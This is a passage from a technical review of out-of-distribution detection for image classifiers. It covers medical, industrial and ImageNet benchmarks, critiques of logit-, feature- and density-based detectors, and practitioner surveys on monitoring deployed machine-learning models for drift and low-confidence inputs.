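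The multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector ranked first, with an average AUROC of about 0.961, and ViM ranked second with 0.807. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. On tissue slides, the detector was almost perfect when the cell type, species, scanner and institution all changed, but did much worse when only the cell type changed. Early network layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, which a new scanner can easily alter.

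The tuning may also have favoured this detector. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned all the methods on held-out images from the same near datasets they used for testing, and this one uses unfamiliar examples to learn how much weight to give each layer. A hospital that doesn't know what will change would have no such examples.

Detecting images from a new scanner may still be useful. OpenOOD v1.5 has an extended test that treats blurred or restyled images as familiar, and Zhang and colleagues report that it is a significant challenge for all current methods. Gutbrod and colleagues prefer to test whether detectors can flag such images, arguing that medical training data are often limited, so a classifier may not cope with the change. A product team has to decide whether it wants these images accepted or flagged before it can use either benchmark to choose a method.

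### Rankings that change with the images

Tajwar and colleagues argued in a 2021 workshop poster that no detector is consistently best across datasets, and larger tests have since supported this. Results differ most between ordinary photographs and more specialised images.

To study industrial images, Krumpl and colleagues built ICONIC-444, a dataset of 3.1 million images in 444 classes, by dropping food and other small objects past the camera of a prototype sorting machine. They handled one class at a time, cleaned the machine after each run and photographed each object only once, which should keep familiar objects out of the unfamiliar sets. They trained classifiers on four tasks, ranging from seven classes of almond products to 324 classes of food. The near out-of-distribution images show other foods, and the far ones show non-food items such as glass and stones.

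The next table compares near-OOD AUROC across the benchmarks. The medical figures are averages over three classifiers, and the industrial figures are averages over four tasks and two network designs.

| Detector | ImageNet | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.532 | 0.799 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.488 | 0.776 |
| ReAct | 0.774 | 0.587 | 0.810 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.716 | 0.843 |
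| ViM | 0.721 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.554 | 0.786 | 0.823 |

The Mahalanobis detector ranks last on ImageNet but beats the softmax baseline, energy and ReAct on both medical and industrial images. Its multi-layer version did best on medical images, but its near AUROC on ImageNet, 0.497, was the lowest of any method applied to an already trained classifier. GRAM, which compares statistics from several layers with those of the training data, did best on industrial images, with a near AUROC of 0.881.

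Softmax did little better than chance on the medical images because the classifiers could be more confident about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones. The surgical classifier's confidence averaged 79% when it identified a familiar instrument as a grasper, but 94% when it gave the same label to an unfamiliar robotic instrument. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the classifier tended to use "grasper" for any instrument that didn't clearly belong to another class.

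Both teams think that features are more informative when the familiar images vary less. The medical images do vary less in pixel brightness than ImageNet, but nobody has shown that this causes the difference. A company with a narrow, uniform set of images should probably start with a feature-based detector. Even so, it can't safely rely on a ranking based on average medical scores, because nearest neighbours scored 0.977 on near brain scans but only 0.554 on near surgical images.

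### Rankings that change with training

How developers train a classifier affects which detector suits it, even when the images and architecture are the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. All the versions learned from ImageNet, but by different methods; some trained on heavily altered or blended images, for example, and others on images designed to fool them. The study used eight unfamiliar datasets and retuned the detectors' settings for every model.

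Detectors' average AUROC tended to rise with classifier accuracy up to the 76% of the standard ResNet-50, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08. A correlation that weak mostly suggests that further gains in accuracy are a poor predictor of detection performance, although some methods, including ReAct, got markedly worse.

The type of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the combination of model and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the model or the detector did alone. Krumpl and colleagues trace much of the effect of the combination to training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images. These methods compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. ReAct relies on the unusually large features that standard training produces, so it works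 less well when training has removed them.

SCALE, a relative of ASH, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied greatly between models. GRAM was more consistent, with an average rank of 6.54. The team used a modified copy of OpenOOD because the copy's GRAM code follows the original method, including its use of intermediate layers, so GRAM's rank here isn't comparable with its much lower scores in OpenOOD v1.5.

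The study also measured how well detectors separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Each figure below is an AUROC.

| Detector | Wrong from right answers on familiar images | Unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones | Unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
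| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM recognises unfamiliar images well but is no better than chance at finding a classifier's errors on familiar ones. The softmax baseline finds those errors well but often confuses misclassified familiar images with new classes. These results support Jaeger and colleagues' point that a test for one problem is a poor guide to the other. A team that mainly wants to catch its classifier's mistakes could catch fewer of them if it replaced softmax with a detector that ranks higher on an OOD benchmark.

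Krumpl and colleagues consider the leading methods on established benchmarks a reliable choice for a model with standard training. For models trained with heavy augmentation or regularisation, they recommend using methods based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours and GRAM, or testing detectors separately on the actual model. Their main results cover only ResNet-50, though a smaller check with vision transformers, a newer type of network, gave similar findings.

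### High scores and costly errors

A product runs at one threshold, while AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a good AUROC may not be enough. The threshold used for FPR95 rejects 5% of familiar inputs, which means a food sorter would throw away one good almond in 20. Krumpl and colleagues call that loss typically unacceptable and recommend FPR99, which reduces it to 1%. Measuring FPR99 takes a large dataset, because with 1,000 familiar test images the threshold would depend on the ten images the detector scored as least familiar.

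On ICONIC-444, GRAM's FPR95 was 20% for non-food objects and 36% for other foods. Its FPR99 was 37% and 55%, respectively, while the softmax baseline's FPR99 for non-food objects was 82.5%. In the almond task, GRAM's FPR95 was 91% for wood pellets and 58% for cigarette butts, errors that are hard to attribute to close resemblance. Larger networks had no clear advantage. The number of contaminants that would reach customers also depends on how often they turn up.

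These results cover only detectors that need no retraining and no unfamiliar examples beyond a small set for tuning. A sorting company could photograph cigarette butts and train its classifier to reject them. The benchmark doesn't measure how much that would help, so it shows the limits of this approach rather than of automated sorting in general.

Factories that inspect parts for defects have a similar problem. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the car-parts maker Valeo and the chip company Intel, examines anomaly detectors, most of which learn only from pictures of good parts. On MVTecAD, a popular dataset of laboratory-made defects, recent models reach AUROCs above 0.999. One of them, GLASS, scored 0.909 on BTAD and 0.792 on VAD, two datasets from real production. SimpleNet, another recent model, scored 0.897 and 0.697. The older PatchCore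 scored higher than both, at 0.955 and 0.880.

Baitieva and colleagues set the threshold for each of eight models so that it missed 2% of defective parts, then measured the share of good parts it cleared. On VAD, even PatchCore cleared only 16.5%, so inspectors would still have to check more than four in five good parts. None of the models cleared more than 28%.

The gap between MVTecAD and the other datasets has several causes. Some researchers had stopped training when the test score peaked, or reported only the best result during training, which makes a method look better than it is. Others had cropped images to the centre, which can reduce false alarms but would miss a defect near the edge. Baitieva and colleagues banned both practices and chose datasets for their difficulty. The difference between laboratories and factories can't explain the whole gap, because a laboratory dataset with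 missing or wrongly assembled components was also hard, with no model scoring above 0.843.

The main comparison may have put some models at a disadvantage because it fixed the length of training in advance. In a separate experiment on VAD, SimpleNet's AUROC rose from 0.684 to 0.825 when training stopped after 12 passes through the data instead of 160, a point chosen using a validation set rather than the test set. A manufacturer with a few labelled defects could choose when to stop training in the same way.

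Image size also changed the ranking. Doubling the width and height of the images raised PatchCore's average score over three datasets from 0.916 to 0.941 but lowered that of another model, RD4AD, from 0.907 to 0.825. Simulated noise, shadows and changes of angle reduced PatchCore's score to 0.744 and RD4AD's to 0.486. PatchCore looks like a reasonable first choice for a factory, but only a trial with the factory's own camera and lighting would show whether it is good enough.

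### What the benchmarks made possible

Much of this criticism relied on shared benchmarks. Gutbrod and colleagues used OpenOOD's code to run more than 20 detectors under the same conditions, as did Krumpl and colleagues in both of their studies. Without it, each team would have had to reimplement most of the methods, and differences between implementations could have been mistaken for differences between detectors. When MVTecAD appeared in 2019, it also improved on existing datasets for visual inspection, most of which contained only textures or simple defects.

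The benchmarks have also changed in response to criticism. OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO, and its CIFAR-10 test omits more than 2,500 images that overlapped with the familiar classes. It puts more weight on near-OOD images, where progress has been slower, and its tuning rules correct a flaw in the first version. These changes make reported improvements more credible, but they don't resolve the separate objection that the task itself is wrongly framed.

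For a product team, the shared code may be more useful than the rankings. The team can replace ImageNet with its own familiar images, add the contaminants or scanner changes it expects, and compare a few detectors on the model it plans to deploy. It should choose the threshold based on how many good inputs it can tolerate rejecting. It should also keep some kinds of unfamiliar image out of the tuning, because the next unfamiliar input will probably be of a kind it has not collected.

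## Can a model trained only on familiar data recognise the unfamiliar?

Better datasets and stricter tuning rules can't fix a detector that measures the wrong thing, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most detectors do. The paper, which extends an ICML 2025 position paper, mainly criticises the large family of detectors that use the logits or features of a classifier trained only on familiar data.

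A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns whatever tells them apart, but its training doesn't reward it for learning what distinguishes both from an aeroplane. A feature-based detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and a logit-based detector measures how unsure the classifier is about which familiar label to give. Neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

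### Features the classifier never needed

Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because the network didn't need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

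To estimate how much a better score could help, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector cannot train on the unfamiliar images, so the team treats the oracle's AUROC as a ceiling and calls its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error. Even the oracle could not clearly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. The largest of the twelve models they compared, a DINOv2 vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of over 5%.

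"Irreducible" is too strong here. A linear classifier can miss a curved boundary, and Li and colleagues call the oracle a proxy for the best possible detector. Earlier layers of a network may also contain information that its final features lack. GRAM and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, which did best on industrial and medical images, both use such layers.

Choosing which features to use is a separate problem. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select a small set of directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet models. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made one of the transformers worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs, so a developer who doesn't know what kinds of unfamiliar images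 the model will receive can't know which directions to select.

### Unsure about the label, or about the input?

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is reasonably unsure how to label them even though they are familiar. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a standard ImageNet network was highly confident about many unfamiliar pictures of striped textures, and every logit-based score performed close to chance on them.

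Li and colleagues tested four logit-based scores on 14 ImageNet models and three unfamiliar datasets. The average FPR95 was above 60% for each score, so a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would also accept most unfamiliar ones. FPR95 varied widely between models. With the maximum logit, for example, it was 85% on ImageNet-OOD for the small ResNet-18 and 45% for the largest DINOv2 model.

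They found similar failures in text. A language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 of at least 95% on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and of 83% to 88% on QNLI, which uses questions about Wikipedia. The SNLI result is weaker evidence because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the model's confident answers there may be correct.

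Adding the feature-based Mahalanobis score to the logit-based softmax score improved detection of textures for some models but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or wildlife photographs.

### More familiar data, less epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty seems better suited to the task, and *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, describes OOD detection as a standard test of epistemic estimates.

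Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about labels. As familiar data accumulate, fewer models remain plausible, and with unlimited data there may be only one. Predictions for an aeroplane would then no longer vary between plausible models, even though it would be as unfamiliar as before. In the Laplace approximation, for example, the curvature of the loss adds up over the training images, so a hundred times as many pet photographs reduce the standard deviation of a weight to roughly a tenth. The team tested this by fitting a Bayesian last layer that sorted images into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, it got worse at detecting other things, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

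How much this argument applies depends on the model. A last layer has relatively few weights, and familiar data can determine all of them. A model that learned about each region of the input space separately would stay uncertain about aeroplanes no matter how many pets it saw. Deep networks probably fall between these extremes. In tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information, the usual epistemic measure, separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs more reliably than two alternatives, though it warns that this may depend on the kind of shift. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore be a useful score, but developers can't assume that more familiar data will improve it.

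### Why low density does not mean unfamiliar

Generative models avoid labels altogether, but to decide where an input came from, one has to compare the familiar and unfamiliar distributions. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)},$$

and a model of the familiar data supplies only $p_{\text{in}}$.

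Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with single numbers instead of images. Familiar numbers come from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is then $\exp(2x-2)$.

| Number | Familiar density | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.0540 | 7.4 |

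The density is about 12 times lower at −3 than at 2, so a density-based detector ranks −3 as stranger. The ratio reverses the order, because 2 is 7.4 times as probable under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while −3 is about 3,000 times as probable under the familiar one. Over all such numbers, ranking by density gives an AUROC of 0.855, and ranking by the ratio gives 0.921, the highest any score can reach.

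A model that fits the familiar data badly can even be a better detector. Suppose a developer can move the centre of the model's bell curve. A centre of 0 fits the familiar numbers best, but detection is best as the centre approaches minus infinity, because larger numbers then always have lower density.

This trick works only because the unfamiliar numbers lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, the shifted model's AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the correct model's would still be 0.855. If they were equally likely to come from either side, the likelihood ratio would be proportional to $e^{2x}+e^{-2x}$, which ranks numbers by their distance from 0, as density does. So density is the right score under some assumptions about the unfamiliar data, and Li and colleagues' example shows only that it is wrong under others.

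Density also depends on the scale of measurement, which is a more awkward problem. If every number $x$ in the example is recorded as $e^x$, the familiar density becomes 0.089 at the point that was −3 and 0.0073 at the point that was 2. The ranking by density reverses although the data are the same, whereas the likelihood ratio at each point does not change.

Generative models of images have failed in similar ways. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites an earlier finding that they can assign a higher likelihood to a different dataset than to their training data. Li and colleagues took the bell curves that the Mahalanobis detector fits to ImageNet features and gradually made them rounder, ignoring how the features actually vary. As the curves fitted familiar images less well, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet.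 It detected wildlife photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often restore accurately from noise without having trained on them.

A model can also be too detailed. Suppose the familiar data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to only ten. A model that learned the frequency of each breed would rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, and this difference would not help it detect unfamiliar things such as aeroplanes.

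Some researchers use typicality instead of density, asking whether an input lies in a region that contains much of the total probability. The answer depends on which property they check. A vector of 100 independent numbers drawn from a standard bell curve usually has a length near 10 and an average near 0. A vector of 100 zeros has a typical average, but its length is 0, which is highly atypical.

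Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the likelihood ratio is the principled score rather than just a fix for density scores. But computing it requires a stand-in for the unfamiliar distribution, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that different assumptions about that distribution lead to different detectors.

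### When detection is learnable

Learning theorists have tried to establish which assumptions are enough. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) further develops a framework that Fang and colleagues set out in 2022. In this framework, a learner is given a list of possible worlds, each pairing a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. It is not told which world is real, and it receives examples only from that world's familiar distribution. It has to produce a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs that makes few errors in whichever world is real.

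Fang and colleagues showed that perfect detection is impossible in general if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, because the same input could come from either. They also proved that ruling out overlap is not enough, at least for learners limited to fairly simple rules. Garov and Chaudhuri extended this to learners with no such limit, which disproved one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures.

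They also distinguished two standards of success. The stricter one, uniform learnability, requires a fixed number of examples to be enough to reach a given accuracy in every possible world. The looser one lets the learner keep drawing examples and decide when to stop, so some worlds may need far more examples than others.

| What is known about the distributions | Learnable if the learner decides when to stop? | Learnable with a fixed number of examples? |
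|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region has no holes or dents | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the familiar data are spread continuously | Yes | No |

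Without a minimum distance, an unfamiliar input could lie arbitrarily close to any familiar example, so no finite collection of pet photographs can rule one out. If the minimum distance is known, the learner can safely accept any input within that distance of a familiar example. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the distributions are always more than 1 apart, and the learner has seen 2, 5 and 5.5. It can then accept anything from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 6.5. More examples gradually fill in the rest of the familiar region, but if that region could be any size, nobody could say in advance how many examples this would take.

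This rule is almost the same as a nearest-neighbour detector with $k=1$, so the theory offers some support for distance-based methods. But the distributions have to be separated in the space where the detector measures distance. Cats and dogs look different in photographs, but the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave them nearly the same features. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do reasonably well because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the most pessimistic theorems do not assume.

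### Broader pretraining

Training on a much wider range of images can help keep unfamiliar things apart in feature space, and Li and colleagues agree that this generally helps. Across 54 models, softmax detection tended to improve almost in line with ImageNet accuracy, up to an accuracy of about 75%. Above that, results on ImageNet-OOD varied more, and the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best models had an unfair advantage because they had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD.

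*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) found that a broadly pretrained network was much better at detecting images from other domains than new classes from the same domain. The paper studies classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, and uses the pretrained network as a "teacher" to guide their training. With its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a Mahalanobis detector applied directly to the teacher wrongly accepted 1.09% of images from other domains, averaged over eight benchmarks. This error rate, known as FPR95, was 81.21% for new classes from the same domain. A factory could reasonably use a pretrained network to catch a picture of something unrelated to its products, but the network might accept most new products of a similar kind.

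### Sample outliers

Training the classifier on examples of unfamiliar things as well addresses the objection more directly, because the classifier can then learn what separates them from the familiar classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of methods for safety-critical systems, reports that detectors trained on labelled outliers tend to do better than others but need complete and relevant examples.

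Li and colleagues tested this requirement with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines that had a third class for anything else, which they filled with cups and skyscrapers. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than skyscrapers. The experiment used only two kinds of outlier, so it shows that a narrow collection fails but doesn't test a broad one.

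Training on outliers can also make a classifier worse at its main task. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Detection improved on most datasets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on familiar classes under covariate shift, such as blurred photographs. They tested only one small network and one outlier collection, so the drop may differ elsewhere. Developers who use outlier exposure should probably still check for it, because a pet classifier trained to treat unusual pictures as unfamiliar may also fail to recognise a cat in a blurred photograph.

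### Later responses

Few papers have answered Li and colleagues directly, and no full rebuttal seems to have appeared. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) acknowledges the objection but does not claim to resolve it. Its method represents uncertainty as a set of possible probabilities and, unlike an ensemble, explicitly compares each new input with the training data. This partly answers the objection, but any such comparison still requires choosing which differences count.

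The most detailed response is *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. It examines a detector that switches off parts of a language model and records how the model's internal representation changes. After removing a flaw from his test data, Balachandran ran the detector in 19 settings across seven datasets. Using these recordings, a linear classifier that had seen labelled unfamiliar examples could separate them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to familiar data matched this performance. Balachandran considers this the same gap that Li and colleagues found between their oracle and real detectors.

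If the labelled classifier does almost perfectly, as in his results, the features contain the information needed for detection, and the difficulty is finding it without knowing what to look for. The vision transformers in Li and colleagues' study showed much the same pattern. The claim that features often lack this information holds for small networks trained on a few classes, like the one that confused dogs with cats, but seems much weaker for large pretrained models.

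*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 detectors on medical images and found that most did significantly worse when an unfamiliar mark on the image looked unlike the region the classifier had learned to use. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though black ink differs more from the lesion. The result fits Li and colleagues' view that a detector built on a classifier is limited by the features the classifier learned.

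Their broadest claim, that using such classifiers for detection is fundamentally flawed, goes further than this evidence. A score that measures something slightly different from unfamiliarity can still be useful if the two usually agree, as they often do for far OOD images. But a developer with only familiar data cannot be sure that they will agree for the next kind of unfamiliar input.

### Predicting errors instead

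Some researchers propose changing the goal of detection instead of the detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues (2023) argue that a monitor should be judged by how many of the model's wrong predictions it discards, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. In their experiments, very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors on OOD detection did not identify the best one at catching errors. Jaeger and colleagues' proposal to score methods against the classifier's mistakes is based on the same idea.

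Changing the goal can also change which methods look good. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) report in *ImageNet-OOD* that complex detectors once considered the best perform about as well as the softmax baseline, or worse, when the aim is to detect failures, including those under covariate shift.

One of Li and colleagues' objections no longer applies if the goal is to predict errors rather than detect OOD inputs. For a photograph of both a cat and a dog, the classifier's uncertainty would cause a false alarm in an OOD detector, but it is a reasonable warning that the classifier may be wrong. Their other objection remains, because when a classifier confidently calls an aeroplane a cat, its confidence does not reveal the error. Predicting errors on new classes is therefore no easier than detecting those classes, although this may matter little to a team that rarely encounters them.

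Researchers also disagree about which shifts a monitor should look for. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks to give the same answer despite changes such as noise or a new hospital's scanner, so using the network's output to detect those changes makes little sense. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, another position paper, recommends using detectors for such changes when the changes are subtle but reduce accuracy. In its case study of a system that outlines polyps in medical images, this use of detectors lowered the expected cost per patient by more than 40%.

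The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because an alarm about a new scanner is useful if the classifier handles that scanner badly and a nuisance otherwise.

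## What do production teams monitor?

An OOD detector or error predictor is useful only if someone runs it on a deployed model and acts on the results. In 2018, Rabanser and colleagues described checks on incoming data as rare. Surveys of practitioners suggest that these checks have since become common, though many deployed models still lack them. The surveys contain much less about OOD detection and uncertainty estimates, because their questions were mostly about monitoring in general.

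### How many deployed models have monitors?

The largest of these surveys ran from January to April 2022. Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, analysed its complete responses from 188 practitioners in 25 countries, mostly data scientists, project leaders and developers. When asked what percentage of the machine-learning projects that reached production had their models "actually being monitored", respondents answered 38.7% on average. Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, report on the same survey, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

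The 38.7% is an average of respondents' personal estimates, so someone who had worked on two projects counts as much as someone who had worked on 50. The estimates also varied widely. About 54% of respondents thought that fewer than 40% of projects had monitoring, while 19% thought that at least 80% did.

The published confidence interval, 38.5% to 38.8%, is far too narrow for the roughly 160 respondents to this question. It seems to measure how precisely 1,000 rounds of resampling estimated the average, rather than how much the average might differ with a different 160 respondents. A more realistic margin is about five percentage points either way. Even that margin assumes a random sample, but Kalinowski and colleagues recruited people through partner companies and social media.

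A newer survey seems much more encouraging. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, and 77% said they monitored their production systems. Of all respondents, 47% used automated techniques, 19% monitored manually, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% combined these approaches.

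The difference between 39% and 77% doesn't show that monitoring doubled, because one question was about projects and the other about people. Suppose ten engineers each look after ten models. If eight of them monitor four models each and the other two monitor none, 80% of the engineers monitor their systems, but only 32% of the models are monitored. The samples also differ, since more than half of the 2025 respondents lived in Pakistan or Australia, while most of the 2022 responses came from Europe and South America.

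### What teams record

In the 2022 survey, 63% of respondents said their projects monitored inputs and outputs, and 62% said outputs and decisions. Both options mention outputs, so the answers don't show how many teams monitored inputs specifically. Only 28% monitored information about how a model reached its predictions, and 13% monitored fairness. None of these options concerned uncertainty or unfamiliar inputs. Respondents could add their own answers, and the few who did mentioned things like feature drift and processor load.

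Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) studied fewer teams in more detail in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*. They held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants described real incidents, including how each problem was discovered and how they found its cause. The table shows some of what the teams recorded systematically.

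| Information recorded | Example | Focus groups, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of predictions | Share of positive predictions | 6 |
| Summaries of inputs | Share of missing values for each input variable | 5 |
| Summaries of actions | How often the system intervened | 4 |
| Outcomes | Share of visitors who bought something | 4 |
| Operation of the model | Response time | 3 |
| Rules for valid inputs | Age must be between 18 and 100 | 2 |

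Most of these entries summarise many inputs at once, and none of the 18 entries in the full catalogue is a score for how unfamiliar a single input is. The researchers avoided suggesting kinds of information to participants, so a team could have had an OOD detector and not mentioned it. But if such detectors had been important in these incidents, someone would probably have mentioned them.

Respondents to the 2025 survey most often named Prometheus and Grafana, which engineers use to monitor software of all kinds. For changes in data, they mentioned more specialised tools, including Evidently AI and Alibi Detect. Alibi Detect is an open-source library that can detect outliers as well as drift, so at least some teams have access to software for checking individual inputs. Naveed and colleagues list it only under data quality and drift.

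### Schema checks

Schema checks apply fixed rules to incoming data. For example, a bank that uses a model to predict loan defaults might require every application to include an income, written as a positive number, and an age between 18 and 100. If the bank's website starts sending ages in months after an update, a 30-year-old's age appears as 360 and fails the check.

A schema check can examine every input, but it catches only inputs that break a rule someone thought to write. If the rules cover one variable at a time, an 18-year-old applicant with 40 years of work experience would pass, because each value is ordinary by itself. A detector that considers the variables together, such as the Mahalanobis distance, might flag this applicant. Schema checks help even less with images, where they cover little more than size and file format, so the pet classifier's check would accept a photo of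 an aeroplane.

### Drift tests

Drift tests, unlike schema checks, apply to whole batches. For example, the bank might compare the ages of this week's applicants with those in its training data.

| Age | Reference | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 20% | 32% |
| 30–39 | 30% | 28% |
| 40–49 | 25% | 20% |
| 50–59 | 15% | 12% |
| 60 and over | 10% | 8% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the techniques that practitioners mentioned in 2025, looks for the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

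$$D = \max_x \bigl|F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of applicants younger than $x$. At age 30 the gap is 32% minus 20%, or 0.12. At 40 it is 60% minus 50%, or 0.10, and it keeps shrinking after that. If no age between these boundaries gives a wider gap, $D$ is 0.12.

With $n$ people in each batch, the usual test at the 5% level raises an alarm if $D$ exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. For batches of 1,000 the limit is 0.061, so the bank gets an alarm. For batches of 100 the limit is 0.19, and the same difference in ages would not trigger one. For batches of a million it is 0.0019, so a gap of a fifth of a percentage point is enough. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, lists this excessive sensitivity at large scale among the open problems of drift detection.

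An alternative is to measure how large the change is instead of testing whether chance could explain it. The population stability index does this by comparing the share of people in each age band:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the reference share for band $i$ and $q_i$ is the new one. The youngest band contributes 0.12 × ln(1.6), or about 0.056, and the total is about 0.08. The result is the same for 1,000 applicants as for a million with the same age distribution, but the bank has to decide how large a value deserves an alarm.

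The alarm may have a harmless cause, such as an advertising campaign aimed at students. A model can also get worse without any change in its inputs. In a recession, applicants might have the same ages and incomes as before but default more often. A test of the inputs can't detect this kind of change, known as concept drift. Only two of the 94 sources in the 2026 review covered monitoring for concept drift, although feature drift, a change in the inputs, was among the most common subjects.

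### Confidence thresholds

Many classifiers produce a confidence score for each prediction, which teams can record with little extra work. The 2025 survey lists these scores among the data that practitioners collect to monitor performance. A system can send low-confidence cases to a person or raise an alarm if their number increases.

A team that sets a threshold on a model's top probability is using the 2016 softmax baseline, a simple uncertainty method and a weak OOD detector, even if the team calls it "routing" or "quality control". Any count of OOD detection users would depend heavily on whether it included such teams. The surveys don't report how many teams set a confidence threshold, so they can't establish how widely OOD detection is used.

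Teams can also use confidence to estimate accuracy when they have no labels. If the pet classifier is well calibrated and its confidence averages 93% over 10,000 pictures, about 9,300 of its answers should be right. But suppose 500 of the 10,000 pictures are now aeroplanes, which it calls cats with 95% confidence, while its confidence and accuracy on pets stay the same. Average confidence rises to 93.1%, but accuracy falls to about 88%. The estimate fails because of the inputs that an OOD detector is supposed to catch.

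### Delayed labels

The most direct way to check a model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but outcomes may arrive late or never. A bank might wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. If it rejects an applicant because of the model's prediction, it never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

Such gaps also make it harder to judge a model by its effect on the business. Leest and colleagues found that four of the seven focus groups tracked outcomes such as customer satisfaction, sales or prevented losses. In some cases, the system's own actions hid the outcomes the team needed. An online shop that recommends one product, for example, can't observe how the same customer would have responded to another. Participants also said that a new model's effect was often small compared with everything else changing at the time.

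Teams can use labels that arrive late to check whether a signal that was easier to collect was useful. The 2026 review recommends reviewing a sample of both flagged and unflagged cases once the results are known. Checking only the flagged cases would show how many alarms were false but not how many failures the monitor missed.

### What monitoring products offer

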